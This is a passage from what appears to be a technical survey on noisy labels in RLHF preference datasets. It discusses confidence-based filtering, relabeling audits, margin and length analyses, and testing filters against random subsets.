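We can't tell from these results which pattern of noise the filters removed. When four of six reward models rank a pair opposite to its label, the annotator may have clicked the wrong response, chosen the longer one, or had a preference that the models don't reflect. Removing pairs of any of these kinds could raise the reward. The researchers also found low-quality prompts among the flagged pairs, and these fit none of the four patterns.

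The prompt-only methods raise a more basic doubt because they never look at the labels. Selecting the prompts with the most tags still raised the reward on Anthropic-HH from 6.001 to 6.720 while discarding about 96% of the data. Better prompts may have more reliable labels. Less training may also have helped, since every model trained for one epoch, so a smaller dataset meant fewer updates. Random subsets of the same sizes, which Lin and colleagues used as a control in their own experiments, would have tested this, but they are not among the 13 methods.

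To identify the pattern, researchers would need to know which removed labels were wrong and how those pairs differed from the others, for example in margin size or length. They could learn this by relabeling a sample of pairs, but not from a trained model's average reward.

### A weak model's most confident labels

Researchers can also use confidence to choose which machine-made labels should replace human ones. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained two small reward models, with 125 million and 500 million parameters, on 30% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, then used them to label the other pairs. Each label always matches the prediction of the model that produced it, so the size of that model's margin equals its agreement with the label.

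They kept the pairs with the largest margins and used them to train a much larger language model with DPO for five epochs. A separate reward model then measured how often the trained model's response scored higher than one from the same model before DPO. The table gives this share for a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column belongs to a method that weights pairs by confidence and drops none:

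| Model and data | Weak labels, top 30% | Weak labels, all | Human labels, first baseline | Human labels, full dataset | Weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, Harmless | 72.3% | 67.4% | 66.2% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| OPT, Helpful | 70.1% | 66.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| OPT, both | 67.7% | 65.9% | 64.4% | 71.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen, Harmless | 70.6% | 66.9% | 65.1% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen, Helpful | 58.7% | 52.3% | 54.4% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
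| Qwen, both | 71.3% | 63.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% | 75.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the confident subset does substantially better than full human annotation. It beats the first human baseline in all six rows. It also clearly beats models trained on the human labels of the full dataset on the harmlessness data, but it ties with them on helpfulness and loses to them on the combination of both.

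The first baseline is probably too low. It reached only 64.4% for OPT and 61.8% for Qwen on the combined data, while another comparison in the paper reports 71.5% and 71.1%, even though the paper describes the training on human labels the same way in both. These figures also come from single runs. In a related test, results for the same model often varied by 2 to 4 points between parts of the test set.

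The starting points may also differ, because before DPO each model learned to imitate the chosen responses, and those depended on who had labeled the pairs. A model with a poor starting point has an opponent that is easier to beat. Afzali and colleagues did compare responses directly for their weighted method, and more than half of the responses from the model trained with it scored higher than those from the model trained on human labels.

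A tiny model could still plausibly compete with annotators. The smaller model agreed with only 63.8% of human labels on the combined data. But if 25% of those labels are wrong, and the model's errors are independent of the annotators', it must be right on about 78% of pairs to agree that often. Its labels would then be slightly more accurate than the human ones, because a model that learns the general pattern doesn't repeat each annotator's random mistakes. The labels it is most confident about should be even more accurate.

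Examples from the dataset fit this explanation. In one, a user asks which foods curb appetite. The weak model confidently chooses an answer that lists salads, whole grains, beans and nuts, while the human label favors one about drinking water and exercising. In another pair, where the weak model has almost no confidence, both responses read "You're welcome", so neither label could be right.

The filtered runs changed both the labels and the selection of pairs. Training on the human labels of the same confident pairs would have shown how much each change contributed, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

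The weak model also passes on systematic errors. In another experiment, Afzali and colleagues added training pairs whose labels favored harmful responses. Weighting the labels by confidence reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. As the share of such pairs rose from 5% to 20%, the larger model's harmlessness result fell from 70.1% to 62.2% without weighting and from 69.3% to 65.1% with it.

### When dropping uncertain pairs costs performance

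The weighted method keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by a number between 0 and 1:

weight = 2 · (σ(m) − 0.5)

Here m is the weak model's margin. A margin of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, a margin of 1.39 gives 0.60, and a margin of 3 gives 0.91. Pairs with small margins therefore have little influence, but they stay in the training data.

Afzali and colleagues compared weighting with keeping only the top 30% or 40% of pairs. Weighting beat the better of the two in all six cases, by 10.6 points for Qwen on helpfulness and by 0.6 to 3.9 points in the other five. Any one of the small leads could be chance, but together they suggest that the dropped pairs still contained useful information. Performance also fell when the threshold was stricter than the best one, and the best threshold differed between datasets.

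The reward-gap results are consistent with this. In the ten-model study, the lowest fifth of HH-RLHF had mostly negative mean reward gaps, and the next fifth was ambiguous. In PrefCleanBench, the average reward on Anthropic-HH fell from 6.333 to 6.057 when the share of pairs removed rose from 30% to 40%. If the data has the same profile there, the higher share discarded more ambiguous pairs. This compares only two runs, but the steady decline on UltraFeedback shows the same loss more clearly.

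## How can one tell which noise a dataset has, and what should be done about it?

Developers can identify the noise in a dataset by having well-informed judges relabel a few hundred pairs and checking which kinds of pairs had wrong labels. They can then choose a treatment that suits that noise, and compare the filtered data with a random subset of the same size before relying on it. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but no published study appears to have tested all of it, so the order of the steps and the numbers below are a proposal.

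The usual measures can miss serious errors. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly flipped preference labels in HH-RLHF and trained a small reward model on the data. The model's accuracy on held-out labels fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people noticed only months after release, when they inspected the data by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

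### Relabel a sample without showing the old labels

One can draw 400 pairs at random and keep them out of all training, including the scorer's, so that the scorer can't have memorized their labels. Parts of the dataset with different origins are best sampled separately, because their shares of wrong labels can differ. In the audit by Min and colleagues, 13% of the labels were wrong in one part of HH-RLHF and 33% in another.

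The judges should know the subject better than the original annotators did and have time to check facts. Min and colleagues gave their judges the same instruction as the original annotators, shuffled the responses and allowed ties. Ties should be counted separately because they indicate pairs without a clear winner rather than wrong labels.

Hiding the old labels matters because people and models easily accept a choice presented to them. In Wu's experiment, 50 people chose between two responses and then justified their choice. In 200 cases, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they objected in only 9% of those cases. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns people's own choices. Wu found more direct evidence in thirteen language-model judges, which gave in at a median rate of 91% when told that the other response was much better and asked to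 reconsider.

Judges make mistakes too, mostly on close pairs, and this can make random flips look like close-call errors. If a label is wrong with probability e and a judge errs independently with probability q, they disagree with probability:

d = e(1 − q) + q(1 − e)

Suppose 20% of labels are random flips, and judges err on 25% of close pairs but only 2% of clear ones. They will disagree with 35% of the labels on close pairs and 21% on clear ones. To correct for this, have two judges label every pair independently. They agree with probability (1 − q)² + q², which gives an estimate of q, and then:

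e = (d − q) / (1 − 2q)

In the example, this correction recovers the true 20% for both kinds of pairs. But at q = 25% it also doubles the statistical uncertainty, so accurate judges are worth paying for. The correction can't detect a bias that the judges share with the annotators.

### Plot the errors against margin size

Score both responses in each relabeled pair with the scorer you plan to use. Sort the pairs by margin size and divide them into four groups of 100. The following numbers are invented, and all three datasets have a noise rate of 20%:

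| Margin size | Dataset A: wrong labels | Dataset B: wrong labels | Dataset C: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20 | 38 | 12 |
| Second smallest | 20 | 24 | 14 |
| Second largest | 20 | 12 | 22 |
| Largest | 20 | 6 | 32 |
| Noise rate if a filter keeps the two larger-margin groups | 20% | 9% | 27% |

Dataset A appears to have random flips, and dataset B appears to have close-call errors. In dataset C, the scorer is most confident where the labels are most often wrong, which suggests that it shares the annotators' bias. Filtering by margin size would help only with dataset B.

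With 100 pairs per group, an error rate of 20% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and the difference between two such groups by about 11. The drop from 38% to 6% in dataset B is reliable, but the drop from 12% to 6% could be chance. In dataset C, the overall rise from 12% to 32% is reliable, but none of the steps between neighboring groups is. Combining the groups into halves of 200 pairs each also shows a clear difference, 13% against 27%. Dataset A could have a modest slope that the sample is too small to show. Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many pairs.

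Lin and colleagues published the closest version of this plot, in which GPT-4 agreed with HH-RLHF labels far more often when the margin was large. That resembles dataset B, but GPT-4 was the only judge. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also compared labels with GPT-4's choices, but sorted the pairs by label agreement. That sorting helps find wrong labels but not their cause, because every label the scorer strongly contradicts lands in the lowest group, whether it was a slip or a considered choice.

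A flat plot can result from random flips, or from close-call errors and a shared bias that offset each other. For example, if half of the errors follow the pattern in dataset B and half the pattern in dataset C, the groups have 25, 19, 17 and 19 wrong labels. The wrong labels in the largest-margin group can be used to distinguish the two cases. A good scorer's ranking is the opposite of nearly all of these labels if they are random flips, but matches many of them if the scorer shares the annotators' bias.

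The same sample also shows what share of right and wrong labels a filter on label agreement would keep. For example, if the scorer agrees with 256 of the 320 right labels and 20 of the 80 wrong ones, filtering would lower the noise rate from 20% to 7%.

### Check for length and for individual annotators

The next step is to compare how often the wrong and the right labels favor the longer response. Suppose 56 of the 80 wrong labels (70%) and 176 of the 320 right ones (55%) do. The gap is 15 points, and with these numbers a gap above about 11 points is unlikely to be chance, so the annotators probably favored length.

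Equal shares don't rule out a length bias, however. If the longer response is truly better in 55% of pairs, random flips would produce wrong labels that favor it only 45% of the time, because each flip reverses the correct choice. It is clearer to sort the pairs by which response the judges preferred and compare the error rates. In the example, 24 of the 200 labels (12%) were wrong where the judges preferred the longer response, compared with 56 of 200 (28%) where they preferred the shorter one. The same comparison works for lists, flattery or any other identifiable feature of the responses.

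The scorer's own preference for length is a poor substitute for this check. In Wu's experiment, flipping 30% of labels at random, regardless of length, raised the correlation between length and reward from 0.16 to 0.29.

Error patterns also differ between datasets. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to predict preferences. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, its errors were mostly on pairs of similar length, while on Nectar they were on pairs whose lengths differed. These errors show where a scorer is weak, but they don't identify which pairs the annotators mislabeled. Filtering the classifier's labels by confidence made them only slightly more accurate, so the researchers kept every pair.

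To see whether errors cluster by annotator, you need to know who labeled each pair. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify annotators. Even if annotators are identified, 400 pairs spread over 40 annotators leave only ten each. At a noise rate of 20%, about one of the 40 will have five or more errors by chance, so it is better to relabel another 50 pairs from each annotator with a high error count before dropping anyone. Someone who picks at random will have about 25 errors in 50 pairs, compared with ten for an average annotator.

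### Choose a treatment

| Result of the audit | Likely pattern | Treatment to try first | Alternative | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors become rarer as the margin grows | Close-call errors | Filter by margin size or give small margins less weight | Relabel close pairs several times if fine distinctions matter | Reversing labels on close pairs |
| Errors are equally common at all margins, and the scorer contradicts most of them | Random flips | Filter by label agreement with an independent scorer | Correct the loss, using the measured flip rate | Filtering by margin size |
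| Errors become more common as the margin grows, or the scorer endorses most of them | Shared bias | Find harmful labels with a targeted validation set | Relabel pairs that differ in the biased feature | Filtering with the same scorer |
| Errors are more common when the shorter response is better | Length-related errors | Balance the lengths or correct the scorer | Relabel pairs with large differences in length | Filtering by uncorrected scores |
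| A few annotators made most of the errors | Careless annotators | Drop or relabel their pairs | Repeat some items to measure consistency | Dropping people only because they disagree with the majority |
| Judges find many ties or two bad responses | Poor pairs | Remove the pairs | Write new responses | Reversing labels |

For a loss correction, the full sample of 400 is enough to estimate a 20% flip rate to within about 4 percentage points. For a shared bias, the validation set needs about 50 to 100 pairs, and it can start with the relabeled pairs in which the judges resisted the bias. Pairs used this way can no longer provide an independent test of the cleaned data.

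If annotation is still under way, correcting the annotators' criteria may be better than continuing to clean their labels. Min and colleagues tested this with HelpSteer2, in which people had scored responses for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who gave these scores different weights. Alice labeled 432 pairs and Bob 8,218, and they agreed on about 73% of Bob's pairs. The researchers used influence functions to find which of Bob's labels conflicted with Alice's examples, then estimated better weights for him. His agreement with her rose by 15.8%, and about 50 of her labels were enough for a good result. But Alice and Bob used the same quality scores, whereas real people may also disagree about how correct a response is.

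Removing careless annotators may help only if the comparisons make them easy to recognize. *Users as Annotators* (2025) dropped the fifth of users estimated to be least attentive, then trained models with DPO. When the paired responses came from two different models, this closed at least half of the gap to a filter based on users' true attentiveness. When the same model wrote both responses, it closed little or none of the gap, because neither response was better on average and careful choices were harder to tell from careless ones.

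### When several patterns occur together

Start with the errors that would mislead the scorer, because filtering with a biased scorer removes labels that could correct the bias. A sensible order is therefore:

1. Drop or relabel the pairs from annotators with confirmed high error rates.
2. Correct the scorer for length and other known biases, or replace it.
3. Score the 400 relabeled pairs again and redraw the plot. The judges don't have to relabel anything, because their choices don't depend on the scorer.
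4. Remove clear pairs whose labels the new scorer contradicts, if the sample confirms that most of these labels are wrong.
5. Filter the remaining pairs by margin size only if errors are still concentrated on close calls.

Not every dataset needs all five steps. Each filter removes some correct labels, so another filter is worth applying only if it catches enough errors to justify that loss.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, which used more realistic close-call errors than Wu did, these errors did about as much harm as random flips. Wu reversed every label on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins did much less harm. This doesn't establish that close calls should be treated first, because annotators who guess on close calls still get about half of them right, so their labels are uninformative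 rather than consistently wrong.

### Test the filter before relying on it

To test a filter, one can train three models with the same settings, one on the filtered pairs, one on a random subset of the same size and one on the full dataset. The random subset shows how much of any change comes from training on less data. If the model trained on the filtered pairs beats the one trained on the random subset but not the one trained on the full dataset, the filter selects better pairs but discards too many.

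*LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of comparison with a 2-billion-parameter model. It used each of five methods to select 10,000 pairs from a pool of 264,000, then compared training on those pairs with training on 10,000 random pairs and on 100,000 pairs. Training on the 10,000 random pairs raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 8.8 to 12.7. Only the method that dropped pairs with small score differences was competitive with random sampling on both this benchmark and a second one. Training on 100,000 pairs beat every selection method, with a score of 14.9 on the chat benchmark. The selection methods kept less than 4% of the pool, and most selected for length, quality or variety rather than correct labels, so a milder confidence filter could do better.

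Comparing a selected subset only with the full dataset can be misleading. *Less is More* (2025) reports that 3,000 selected pairs did about as well as a full dataset 20 times larger. If 3,000 random pairs did equally well, the result would show only that the dataset had more pairs than the model needed.

The next step is to inspect the pairs that the filter kept. Judges can relabel 200 of them, excluding any from the sample used to set the threshold. At a noise rate of 10%, this gives an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points. It also helps to compare how often the longer response wins, and the average length difference, before and after filtering, because selection can change length unintentionally. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, the selected tenth of a dataset had clearly longer responses than the full dataset, although the method favored small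 margins.

| Trained model | Pairs the filter kept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as with the random subset | Noise rate unchanged | The score doesn't identify the errors, as with margin size and random flips |
| Worse than with the random subset | Noise rate higher | The scorer shares the annotators' mistakes |
| Higher raw win rate, but no gain after correcting for length | Longer response wins more often | The filter has strengthened a preference for length |
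| Same as with the random subset | Noise rate lower | The remaining pairs are too easy or too narrow, or the test is too small |

The final judge should not be the scorer or a model closely related to it. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses. Even when half of a reward model's training labels were flipped, its own scores for its picks rose with the number of candidates, but a reward model trained on the original labels scored those picks no higher than random ones.

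Detecting small differences in win rate requires many test prompts and repeated training runs. A win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points with 200 prompts and about 3.5 with 805. More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs, so each of the three models should be trained with several random seeds.
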